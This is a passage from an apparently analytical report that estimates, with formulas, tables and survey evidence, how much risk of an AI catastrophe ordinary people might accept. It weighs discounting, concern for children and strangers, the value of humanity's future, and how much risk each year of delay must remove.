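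A pure time preference of 1% to 3% is therefore reasonable for an ordinary adult, with Jones's 1% and Bostrom's 3% as the ends of that range. None of the three estimates is strong on its own. Longtermists argue for a rate of zero, but they are mainly concerned with what people owe to later generations.

Present bias cancels out because nearly all of a person's remaining life is in the future, with or without AI. If it lowers both V0 and V1 by a quarter, the ratio V0/V1 stays the same, and so does the break-even risk.

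Strong impatience about the next few years also makes little difference to the risk a person would accept. Suppose someone discounted her own years as the median respondent discounted other people's lives: at 17% a year for the first five years, about 5% until year 25, and 2% to 3% after that. For an AI that would extend her life from 40 certain years to Bostrom's 1,400, her break-even risk would be about 27%. With a constant rate of 3%, it would be 28%.

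### Does the risk of extinction make people more impatient?

People have less reason to save for a future that may never come, so the danger of extinction might itself make them discount more. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the effect of extinction risk with that of ordinary mortality. In its model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. People have no pure time preference, so these two risks are their only reasons to be impatient.

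A selfish person values a benefit next year at (1 − m) × (1 − M) of its value now, where m is her annual risk of dying individually and M is the annual risk that everyone dies. If both risks are 1%, that is about 98%. She doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else, so both risks affect her impatience equally.

For someone who values her descendants' wellbeing as much as her own, births offset deaths. If b is the birth rate, the weight on next year becomes (1 − m) × (1 − M) × (1 + b), which equals 1 − M when births replace deaths. Her own mortality then no longer makes her impatient, but the risk of extinction still does, because extinction would kill her descendants too. Growiec and Prettner also consider someone who cares about descendants only as far as they carry her genes. A child carries about half of them, so births offset only part of her mortality. Extinction risk affects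 impatience at least as much as personal mortality does, and more in anyone who cares about descendants.

The paradox in the title is that people may become less willing to pay to prevent extinction when they come to believe the risk is high. For example, with a pure time preference of 2% a year, an endless future is worth 50 present years if there is no risk of extinction, 33 if the risk is 1% a year, and 25 if it is 2%. Lowering the risk from 1% to zero gains 17 present years, while lowering it from 2% to 1% gains only eight.

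But removing the whole risk is worth more when the risk is higher. It is worth 25 present years if the risk starts at 2%, compared with 17 if it starts at 1%. The paradox therefore applies to measures that leave much of the danger in place. Growiec and Prettner make a similar exception for measures that people believe will succeed. Their argument is purely theoretical, and they offer no evidence that people who fear extinction save less or plan less far ahead.

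A break-even calculation already includes the risk of an AI catastrophe as p, so raising the discount rate to account for that risk would count it twice.

### Why impatience works in both directions

Impatience makes centuries of extra life less valuable, which lowers the risk people should accept. It also makes a better life worth less the later it starts, which favours an early launch. The table shows both effects for someone who has 40 years left without AI and would have a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. For the last two columns, the current risk of catastrophe is 10% and her chance of dying in the next year is 0.8%, the world average.

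| Pure time preference | Break-even risk if life is only longer | Break-even risk if life is also 50% better | Points of risk a year's delay must remove if life is only longer | Points a year's delay must remove if life is also 50% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 65% | 76% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3% | 28% | 52% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 12% | 42% | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Both break-even risks fall as impatience rises, as they do in Jones's model when AI reduces mortality.

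As in Bostrom's model, impatience favours delaying AI if it would only lengthen life, but can favour haste if it would also improve life immediately.

Suppose that life after launch would be q times as good as it is now, and that the current risk is P. Each extra percentage point of pure time preference changes the risk reduction that a year's delay must achieve by about

(1 − P) − 1/q

percentage points. Impatience therefore favours launching early when P is below 1 − 1/q, and waiting when it is above. If life would become twice as good, the dividing line is a risk of 50%. If it would become 10% better, the line is 9%.

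People who are comfortable have less to gain from an early launch. With a gamma of 2 in Jones's model, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better for an American with average consumption, so impatience is a reason to launch early only if the risk is below 14%. For someone who consumes half as much, life could become 40% better, and the threshold rises to 29%. Both figures assume that the wealth would arrive at once. If living standards rose gradually after the launch, impatient people would have less reason to hurry.

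## How much people care about strangers, children and future generations

An AI catastrophe would kill the person weighing the risk along with her family, her friends and billions of strangers. Most people care about these others to some degree. How much this concern changes the risk they would accept depends less on its strength than on whether the others stand to gain or lose as much as they do.

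### What people give to strangers

Individual Americans gave $394 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). That was about 1.7% of their disposable income, down from a peak of 2.4% in 2000 and 2005, according to Uchida's *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* (2026). Charities working in international affairs received $33 billion of the $617 billion that individuals, companies, foundations and estates gave. If individuals gave these charities the same share of their donations as donors overall did, that came to less than 0.1% of their disposable income.

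Governments of rich countries spent 0.26% of national income on foreign aid in 2025, down from 0.34% a year earlier, according to the OECD (2026). It was the largest fall on record, and the United States cut its aid by 57%. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7%. Aid is an imperfect measure of concern for strangers, because governments also give it for strategic reasons. Ukraine received $45 billion, including aid from EU institutions, which was more than the donor governments gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa.

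People are much more generous in experiments. In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred such experiments. Players gave away 28% on average, though 36% of them gave nothing. A later reanalysis, listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications under *Dictator games*, mostly supports these results but finds a significant difference when players can also take money from the other person. Players are also sharing money that a researcher just gave them, so the 28% is a poor guide to what they would give from their wages.

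Generosity also depends on who receives the money. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Social discounting and delay discounting*, asked how much people would give up so that someone else could have $75. The amount fell as the other person became more socially distant, steeply at first and then more slowly. Researchers who adapted this kind of experiment for poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia found no effect of social distance, so the pattern may not be universal.

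*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), the largest study of favouritism, covers 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided an imaginary $1,000 between two equally well-off people, a stranger and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or someone of the same religion. In another question, they divided the money between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world. On average, they gave 37% to the more distant person. About 27% of respondents split the money equally in every question, and 6% always gave the more distant person nothing. Country averages ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia.

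A 37% share means people give a stranger's wellbeing about 60% of the weight they give to someone closer if gamma is 1, and about a third if gamma is 2.

*Moral Universalism* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2021) found that Americans' answers to similar questions about imaginary money predicted their choices with real money about as well as one set of real choices predicted another. People who favoured their own group less gave more to national and global charities and less to local ones, but did not donate more overall. *How to properly measure moral universalism* objects that some respondents may give Americans more than foreigners because a dollar buys less in the United States. The measure would then count a concern for equality as favouritism.

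These divisions show how people weigh strangers against friends, but not how they weigh strangers against themselves. Donations give a rough upper limit on the weight people give strangers relative to themselves. Suppose an American who spends $56,000 a year could send a dollar to someone who lives on $1,000. With a gamma of 1, the dollar is worth 56 times as much to the recipient as to her. If she keeps it even though she believes it would arrive, she gives the stranger's wellbeing less than 1/56 of the weight she gives her own. With a gamma of 2, the limit is about 1/3,000.

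### Why equal concern for strangers cancels out

Cappelen and colleagues describe an altruistic person as someone who adds other people's utility to her own, after multiplying each person's utility by a weight. If a is the weight she gives to each person, with a weight of 1 for herself, her break-even risk is

p* = 1 − (sum of a × V0) / (sum of a × V1)

where V0 and V1 are the values of each person's remaining life without the AI and with a successful one. Suppose that success would make everyone's remaining life twice as valuable. The second sum is then twice the first whatever the weights are, so the break-even risk is 50% for a selfish person and for a saint. The saint has more to lose in a catastrophe, but also more to gain from success, and in the same proportion.

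This does not apply to spending on safety. If the woman pays for safety herself, everyone benefits, so the more she cares about others, the more she should be willing to pay.

When people's prospects differ, an altruist's break-even risk is a weighted average of the individual break-even risks of everyone she cares about, including herself. Each person's weight is proportional to a × V1, where a is how much she cares about them and V1 is how good their life would be after a success. Concern for people alive today therefore cannot raise her break-even risk above the highest individual one or lower it below the lowest.

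Suppose that AI would double the remaining lives of people in rich countries from 40 years to 80 but do nothing for anyone else. A selfish person in a rich country would accept a 50% risk. If she cared about the rest of the world combined as much as she cared about herself, she would accept 33%. If she cared about it ten times as much, she would accept 8%. If AI instead helped the poor most, her concern for them would raise the risk she accepts.

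A person can care about the rest of the world ten times as much as about herself while caring very little about each individual. If she gives each of seven billion people one hundred-millionth of the weight she gives herself, their combined weight is 70 times her own. A weight this small would not show in her donations, because a donation helps only a few people at a time. Low charitable giving therefore cannot show that people would be indifferent to a catastrophe that killed billions. But few people's concern grows in strict proportion to the number of victims, so multiplying a small weight by seven billion probably overstates their total concern.

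### Children, parents and the young

People care far more about their children than about strangers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's withdrawn guidance valued a child's life at twice an adult's, partly based on surveys of parents.

Bequests are harder to interpret. Americans left $62 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA, and families usually inherit most of what people leave. But someone who doesn't know how long she will live may save for her own old age and die before spending the money, so her children inherit savings she never set aside for them. Bequests also leave out what parents spend on their children while they are alive, such as on education.

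Concern for children changes the break-even risk because children have more years to lose. The table shows the break-even risk for a woman with 40 years left who discounts at 3% a year and gives equal weight to everyone she counts. It assumes that a successful AI would give each of them 1,400 years of life, which is Bostrom's figure.

| Whom she counts | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Only herself | 28% |
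| Herself and a child with 70 years left | 19% |
| Herself and two such children | 16% |
| Herself and a parent with 15 years left | 46% |
| Herself, two children and one parent | 28% |

At a 3% discount rate, the child's ordinary 70 years are worth nine-tenths as much as 1,400 years, so the child has little to gain from living longer. If the woman has one child and gives that child twice the weight she gives herself, the 19% falls to 16%, the same as with two children. In the last row, her concern for her parent almost exactly offsets her concern for her children, which supports Bostrom's view that family ties may make little difference overall. Without discounting, every figure in the table would be above 95%.

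Family ties matter more for the timing. Suppose the current risk is 10%, she does not discount, and the chance of dying in the next year is 0.3% for her, 0.01% for each child and 2% for her parent. If she counts only herself, a year's delay must remove 0.2 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. If she also counts two children, it needs to remove only 0.02 points, because they will almost certainly survive the wait. If she counts herself and her parent, it must remove about one point.

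Many people also favour younger strangers over older ones. Respondents in one survey, for example, equated saving one 20-year-old with saving seven 60-year-olds. Suppose the younger person has 60 years left, the older one has 20, and AI would give each another 40. If every year counts equally, the break-even risk for the pair is 50%. Weighting each year by the respondents' preference for the young lowers it only to 45%.

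### Is extinction worse than the deaths it causes?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this prediction on 2,507 people, who were members of the British and American public and students at Oxford. It replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of people, to make recovery from the smaller one more plausible. Most participants ranked the absence of a catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe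 and 80% of people dying, or between 80% and everyone dying.

Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. The last described that future as very long and "better than today in every conceivable way". The table shows how many participants found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from 0% to 80%.

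| Version | British public | American public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-run future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people seem to think first of the victims, and the smaller catastrophe kills nearly as many people as extinction would. Thinking about the long run changes many answers, but simply reminding participants of it did not produce a clear majority in either country who found extinction uniquely bad. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to hold that view, as were people who worked on or supported reducing existential risk. In the latter group, 86% held it without any prompt, though the group had only 28 people. Schubert (2019), in a blog post also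 called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that ordinary people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most have hardly thought about it.

The unprompted answers are still compatible with a strong dislike of extinction. Someone who thinks the first step is worse believes that killing everyone is less than twice as bad as killing 80%. Counting deaths alone, it would be only 1.25 times as bad. If harm is proportional to deaths and extinction adds a further loss, these respondents could put that loss at up to 60% of the harm from all the deaths.

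This suggests that, for most unprompted respondents, a 10% chance that everyone dies would be at least as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, but no worse than the certain death of roughly 16%. A further loss of 60%, the top of that range, would lower the break-even risk from 50% to 38% for an AI that doubles everyone's remaining life, and from 28% to 20% for the woman in the earlier table if she counts only people with her own prospects. For respondents who find extinction uniquely bad, the answers set no upper limit on the further loss, so their break-even risk could be close to zero.

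The version with the wonderful future may not apply directly to AI, because participants read that humanity would enjoy this future as long as it survived. If only AI could bring such a future, people who care about it would also have a reason to take the risk.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* measures a risk of human extinction by multiplying its probability by the world's population. It discusses a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. One estimate put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million over ten years, which amounts to as many as 120 expected deaths. A 10% risk of extinction from AI would amount to about 800 million. This method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of people, and it gives no weight to humanity's future.

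A selfish person has the same 10% chance of dying whether the risk is shared or separate. She might prefer the shared risk, because if she survived, so would all her friends. Someone who cares about her descendants prefers separate risks. Growiec and Prettner cite the economist Arthur Robson's finding that separate risks are better than a shared one for the survival of a family line, even when each person's chance of dying is the same.

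In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that two-thirds or more of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad, while between 21% and 27% thought it neither good nor bad. The median American put the probability of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%. Because these thresholds concern how to rank public problems, they don't measure how much risk people would accept in exchange for a benefit.

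The thresholds also shifted easily. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% among Americans who first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, compared with 20% among those who did not. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority relative to health care, education and other problems. A short course in weighing probabilities against consequences did not change people's priorities either.

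People also struggle to reason about several extinction risks at once. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to divide $100 million among projects against three possible catastrophes in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the chances of survival multiply. If the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% improves the overall chance of survival more than raising the second to 80%. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive.

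### What saving and birth rates show

Some people who favour faster AI development argue that behaviour is better evidence than surveys. If people valued humanity's future far above their own lives, they would save most of their income for later generations. Instead, they spend most of it on themselves and their children. Birth rates seem to support this too, since women in most rich countries now have fewer than the roughly two children each needed to keep the population steady.

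However, the same argument would lead to false conclusions in other cases. People give very little of their income to strangers who are alive today, but that does not mean they would accept a small payment to let those strangers die. Many people save too little for old age even though they want to reach it. Later generations will also probably be richer, so even someone who cares about them as much as about people alive today has a reason to spend the money now.

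More importantly, one person's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives. Suppose that a woman values future generations as much as a million years of her own life. At HHS's value of $611,000 per year of life, that is worth $611 billion to her. Suppose also that $1 trillion of safety spending would lower the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Her $1,000 would buy a reduction worth about 18 cents to her, so she would keep the money. But she would vote for a tax of $2,900 on every American to pay for the whole programme, because the full reduction is worth over $180 million to her.

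Birth rates are also weak evidence, for a similar reason. People have fewer children because of the cost, their careers or the lack of a partner, and no couple's decision determines whether humanity continues. Low birth rates do suggest that few people feel a strong duty to create as many happy people as possible. Schubert and colleagues found the same when they surveyed people on whether an extra happy person makes the world better. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

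But people can care about the future without wanting it to contain more people. Growiec and Prettner distinguish between adding up everyone's wellbeing and caring about the average in each generation. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, someone who adds up wellbeing gives the generation alive in a century about 61% of the weight of today's, because it will be smaller. Someone who cares about the average gives both generations the same weight, except for a discount for the chance that humanity dies out first.

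Many people express concern for future generations when asked directly. *Responsibility to future generations* reports this concern across 34 countries, even when acting on it would leave people alive today somewhat worse off, with little variation by age or political ideology. But the share expressing concern ranged from 25% to 79% in earlier European surveys, which asked in different ways about protecting the environment for future generations.

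People's views on what governments should do are more informative than their own saving, because governments can affect the risk and everyone shares the cost. The median American in one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, and 63% agreed that this should be the very highest priority. But when Americans in another survey ranked eight public problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median respondent in that survey put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and 92% of respondents in the first thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. With those beliefs, someone who valued future generations as much as a million years of her own life would have ranked extinction first.

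## A worked estimate for ordinary citizens

The estimate below is this report's own and combines the evidence on lifespans, discounting, risk aversion and concern for others. It starts with the simplest formula and adds one consideration at a time.

### Longer and richer lives

Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying without AI, m1 her chance after a successful launch, and r her discount rate, which here means pure time preference alone. If these rates stay constant, the rest of her life is worth 1/(r + m) present years. Substituting this into p* = 1 − V0/V1 gives

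p* = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0)

The numerator is how much AI lowers her yearly chance of dying. The denominator is the rate at which she currently discounts her future, which combines impatience and her yearly chance of dying. If she has 40 years left, m0 is 2.5%. With the life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, m1 is 0.07%, and with one of 60 years it is 1.7%.

Risk aversion over years of life lowers every result. With a gamma above zero, the break-even risk becomes 1 − (V0/V1)^(1 − gamma).

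| Life expectancy after success | Gamma for years of life | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 0 | 97% | 44% | 19% |
| 1,400 years | 0.26 | 93% | 35% | 15% |
| 60 years | 0 | 33% | 15% | 7% |
| 60 years | 0.26 | 26% | 11% | 5% |

The 10% column describes someone much more impatient than the evidence suggests most people are.

Bostrom also tries an exponential utility function, in which a person becomes more averse to risk as the number of years at stake grows. With his settings, the break-even risk for 1,400 years is 85% without discounting, compared with 93% under the power function in the table. At a 3% discount rate it is 43% instead of 35%, because discounting shrinks the stakes and the exponential function implies less risk aversion when stakes are small. He prefers the power function because it usually fits the studies better.

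To add wealth, take Jones's utility function with a gamma of 2 for money, in which a year at c times today's American consumption is worth 7 − 1/c. If consumption grows at a rate g, the rest of a person's life is worth

7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g)

Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and that the discount rate is 3%. If AI lengthens life but leaves growth at 2%, the break-even risk is 45% for 1,400 years of life and 16% for 60 years. Growth of 10% raises these figures to 48% and 20%, and unlimited wealth raises them to 50% and 24%, so the extra wealth adds only three to eight percentage points. With a gamma of 1, the break-even risks at 10% growth are 62% and 34%, but only if that growth continues for the rest of a very long life.

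In a discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter notes that many people, religious or not, see the pursuit of immortality as hubris and might dislike a transformed world almost as much as the end of humanity. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only 1.8 times as much as an ordinary 40 years. Someone who would find each year after the launch less than 56% as good as a year now should therefore refuse the AI even if it were perfectly safe.

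### Adding concern for the future

Now suppose that the person also values humanity's survival beyond her own lifetime, and let F be what that is worth to her. Since only a catastrophe would take F away, it adds equally to V0 and V1, and the break-even risk becomes

p* = (V1 − V0) / (V1 + F)

F appears only in the denominator because caring more about the future gives her more to lose but doesn't change her gain from the AI. The table uses a 3% discount rate and assumes no risk aversion.

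| Value of the future (F) | Break-even risk for 1,400 years | Break-even risk for 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 15% |
| 0.6 times V0 | 33% | 10% |
| 10 times V0 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 100 times V0 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 times V0 | 0.08% | 0.02% |

Someone whose F is ten times V0 would give up the rest of her life to lower the risk of extinction by about ten percentage points, even if she ignored everyone else now alive. If her F were a thousand times V0, she would do so for a tenth of a percentage point, which probably few people would do. The 0.6 is the highest value consistent with most people's unprompted answers in the survey by Schubert and colleagues.

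Matthew Barnett, a writer who argues for faster AI development, thinks F is small for most people, partly because of how they handle money and how few children they have. A critic of Bostrom's paper disagrees, pointing out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. The critic adds that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. Bostrom replies that governments spend much less on long-term problems than on amenities for people alive today, and often leave later generations with large debts.

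Both sides could be right about how people behave, because F does not have to be large to change the decision. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, someone who expects 1,400 years from the AI should refuse it only if F is more than about six times V0. But someone who expects 60 years should refuse it if F is more than 0.6 times V0, a fairly ordinary level of concern.

The formula assumes that a successful AI leaves the long-run future as good as it would have been without AI. If AI also made that future 10% better, the person whose F is a thousand times V0 would accept a 9% risk instead of 0.08%. For someone who cares that much about the future, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on whether AI would improve humanity's prospects, rather than on how much longer she would live.

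The risk she would accept also depends on what happens in a catastrophe. Some of Bostrom's critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failure would be as bad for her as the rest of her ordinary life is good, the highest risk she would accept falls from 44% to 28%. But Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If she had an even chance of surviving a failure and living out her ordinary life, she would accept a risk of up to 61%.

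### Four citizens

An adult's yearly chance of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. The table below uses round figures from such a curve for a rich country, with a yearly chance of 0.07% at age 30, 0.4% at 50 and 3.5% at 75. For a poor country, the chance is three times as high at every age. The table shows how these death rates change the break-even risk for an AI that would give everyone 1,400 years, if only length of life counts and the discount rate is 3%.

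| Person | Years left | Break-even risk with constant mortality | Break-even risk with rising mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, counting only herself | 49 | 39% | 23% |
| The same woman, counting two children aged 5 equally | 49 | 33% | 14% |
| Worker aged 50 | 31 | 51% | 41% |
| Aged 75 | 12 | 73% | 71% |
| Aged 30 in a poor country, counting only himself | 37 | 46% | 34% |

Using realistic, age-dependent death rates matters most for the young, because a constant rate with the same life expectancy wrongly gives them a large chance of dying early. A 75-year-old's risk of death is already high, so assuming a constant rate changes the estimate little.

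The next table adds the other considerations. It compares two kinds of success, because people do not know what AI would bring. A modest success halves the chance of death at every age, which adds five to eight years of life, and raises growth to 5%. This is close to what the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects from rapid progress. A radical success brings 1,400 years and unlimited wealth. The other assumptions are:

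- The discount rate is 3%, and gamma for years of life is 0.26.
- Wealth makes life 3% better after a modest success and 10% better after a radical one, roughly as in Jones's function with a gamma of 2. In the poor country these gains are twice as large.
- F is 0.6 times the value of the lives that the person counts.

| Person | Modest success | Radical success | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
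| Aged 30, counting only herself | 4% | 16% | 11% |
| The same woman, counting two children | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Worker aged 50 | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Aged 75 | 14% | 51% | 37% |
| Aged 30 in a poor country, counting only himself | 7% | 26% | 17% |

If each person thinks modest and radical success are equally likely, the parent should refuse a 10% risk of catastrophe and the others should accept it, though the benefits only just outweigh the risk for the childless 30-year-old. If they expect only modest success, everyone except the 75-year-old should refuse. A 50% chance of 1,400 years of life is much more optimistic than the experts' forecasts. If the chance of radical success is 10% and success is otherwise modest, the 50-year-old worker's break-even risk falls from 18% to 10%.

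The man in the poor country accepts more risk than a 30-year-old in a rich one because he has fewer years to lose and more to gain from wealth. The size of the wealth effect is a guess, since Jones's function doesn't work at very low incomes. The result also assumes that new treatments reach him immediately. If only length of life counts, his break-even risk for 1,400 years falls from 34% to 29% if the treatments arrive 20 years late, and to 14% if they arrive 40 years late, since he would probably die before reaching 70.

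### Which inputs matter most

The 50-year-old worker's 18% can serve as a central estimate, but it depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes one at a time.

| Change for the 50-year-old worker | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| No concern for the future (F of zero) | 26% |
| F of 10 times V0 | 3% |
| F of 1,000 times V0 | 0.04% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 38% |
| Gamma for years of life of 0 | 24% |
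| Gamma for years of life of 0.8 | 5% |
| No gain from wealth | 15% |
| Life twice as good after a radical success | 33% |
| Only a modest success is possible | 7% |
| Radical success is certain if there is no catastrophe | 27% |

Concern for the future affects the result most, because F has no upper limit. Varying the other inputs keeps the result between 5% and 38%. Wealth, which dominates much of the economic debate, makes little difference unless it improves life far more than Jones's function allows.

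The inputs that most affect the estimate are also the hardest to measure. The studies behind a gamma of 0.26 concern ordinary lifespans, and no study has measured F directly. The acceptable risk for a middle-aged person in a rich country can therefore be estimated only roughly, at about 5% to 40% if she cares mainly about people alive today, and a few percent or less if she cares strongly about humanity's survival.

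### How much risk a year's delay must remove

The same quantities show when it is worth waiting. If the risk today is p and AI would only lengthen life, the risk reduction per year of delay must be at least

m0 − m1 − p × (r + m0)

This is Bostrom's rule for when to stop waiting, with discounting included. The harm from waiting is m0, her chance of dying before the launch, minus m1, the small yearly risk of death she would face even after a success. The last term is the benefit of postponing a launch that may kill her. The riskier the launch, the less she loses by missing or postponing it.

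For the person with a constant 40 years left, a 3% discount rate and a 10% risk, these terms are 2.5, 0.07 and 0.55 percentage points. Waiting must therefore remove 1.9 points a year.

The required reduction becomes negative when p is greater than (m0 − m1)/(r + m0), the break-even risk. Above that level, delay is worthwhile even if it makes the AI no safer. Some supporters of a pause argue that if AI is going to kill everyone in ten years, five more years of life are worth having. Opponents reply that this is true of an asteroid, which brings no benefits, but not of AI. Under the formula, with constant mortality and a 3% discount rate, the supporters' argument works at risks above 44% if success would bring 1,400 years of life, and above 15% if it would bring 60.

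If people also place a value F on the future, the required reduction in risk is multiplied by V1/(V1 + F). That lowers it from 1.9 percentage points to 0.3 if F is ten times V0, and to 0.003 if F is a thousand times V0.

The chance of dying in the coming year is what matters for real people. The table shows the reduction each person should require for a radical success, leaving out F and risk aversion. The last column also includes the gain from wealth.

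| Person, facing a 10% risk of catastrophe | No discounting, life only longer | 3% discount rate, life also better |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | None | None |
| Worker aged 50 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Aged 75 | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Aged 30 in a poor country | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |

The 30-year-old in the rich country already has the 0.07% yearly risk of death that Bostrom assumes everyone would have after a successful launch. She loases almost nothing by waiting a year, and would wait even if it made the AI no safer. This result is sensitive to the death rate used, and accidents, violence and drugs keep the real rate for young Americans above the smooth mortality curve. At a rate of 0.25%, which is typical for Americans in their thirties, she should wait a year only if that cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.15 percentage points, assuming she doesn't discount future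 years.

The formula treats a death during a delay as being as bad as a death in a catastrophe. Barnett defends this by arguing that someone who forces a surgeon at gunpoint to stop an operation that would have saved your life has harmed you, and that a government that blocks medical progress does the same. But many people think killing is worse than failing to save. Their view would justify a delay for smaller reductions in risk than the table shows.

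### Guesses at the common-sense figure

In a 2025 exchange on an online forum, three participants guessed how much each year of delay would have to reduce existential risk, which is somewhat broader than extinction risk, for ordinary people to accept it. They guessed 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percentage points, and none of them had survey evidence.

One participant argued for 0.1 points because people care more about their children, and about humanity having a future, than about defeating ageing. Most people don't seem to think death is very bad after a long and healthy life. The participant started from the 0.25% death rate of Americans in their thirties and roughly halved it to allow for concern for children.

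The participant who guessed 0.01 percentage points doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. One reply was that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons. Another was that people favour whatever is already happening. They might refuse to speed AI up by a year if that added 0.1 points of risk, yet also refuse to delay it by a year to remove 0.1 points. These choices are equivalent under the formula, but the risk people would accept may depend on which one a government offers them.

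The argument for 1 point was that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. An opponent objected that they spend even less on research into ageing, so by the same reasoning people hardly mind dying of old age. The reply was that much ordinary medicine slows the damage people call ageing, as do campaigns against smoking and air pollution. The opponent partly accepted this. It is a good reply, but it shows only that people want longer lives, not what risk to their children they would accept to get them.

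Each of the three guesses is reasonable for some people. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and success would be radical, a selfish person in a rich country should require about 0.01 points at age 35, 0.1 points in their early forties and 1 point at 63. These ages hardly change with the discount rate. People who care about their children and the future would require less, so 1 point is too high for most adults. For a typical middle-aged person, 0.1 to 0.3 points is more plausible.

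One participant also guessed that, if delay did nothing to make AI safer, common sense would favour delaying it indefinitely once it would kill 5% to 20% of people in expectation, though the real common-sense limit might be much lower because most people dislike risk. The 5% to 20% range is close to the worked estimate, in which the 50-year-old's break-even risk is 7% for a modest success and 18% for an even chance of a radical one.

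### Would a 1% rule make extinction likely?

A critic of the highest guess argued that a society which consistently demanded a 1-point reduction in risk for each year of delay would probably destroy itself. It would accept a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress, and its total risk over a century would be 63%.

People do not have to take this gamble every year. Once a superintelligence exists and has not killed everyone, they may never face a similar choice again. Under the rule, society stops waiting when another year would reduce the risk by less than 1 percentage point, and it accepts the risk that remains. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, society reaches that point after six or seven years and launches at a risk of about 10%.

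The objection is stronger when safety research is slow but steady. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 0.9 points a year. The 1% rule requires launching immediately, even though waiting 50 years would lower the risk to 5%. Most of today's adults would die during the wait, so someone who cares only about them might accept that result, but anyone who cares about today's children or people born in the meantime should reject it.

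Even a selfish person should accept a smaller reduction in risk from each year of waiting when the risk is higher. With the world's average death rate of 0.8% a year and no discounting, she should require a reduction of 0.65 percentage points when the risk is 10%, but only 0.33 points when it is 50%. A fixed 1% rule is therefore least accurate when the risk is highest. By these thresholds, she should keep waiting in the example, at least until she is old enough that her own chance of dying changes the answer.

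The choice between 0.1 and 1 point may matter less in practice than how much a delay would reduce the risk. One participant thought that even the 1% rule would justify a delay of about ten years in building AI far beyond human ability, and put the chance that the world would do nearly as much as the rule required at only about 7%. The same participant guessed that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk, while the defender of the 1% figure doubted that any delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount. Halving a 20% risk in five years removes an average of 2 points a year, which is enough for everyone in the comparison except the 75-year-old.

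## What people say when asked about acceptable AI risk

The worked estimate suggests that a middle-aged worker in a rich country could accept a risk of about 18%. People ask for a much lower risk in surveys. In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight.

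### How the Australian survey arrived at "4,000 times"

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, University of Queensland psychologist Noetel (2026) estimates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times the aviation standard if expert forecasters are right, and 30,000 times if AI experts are. He doesn't show the calculation, but his figures suggest how he did it.

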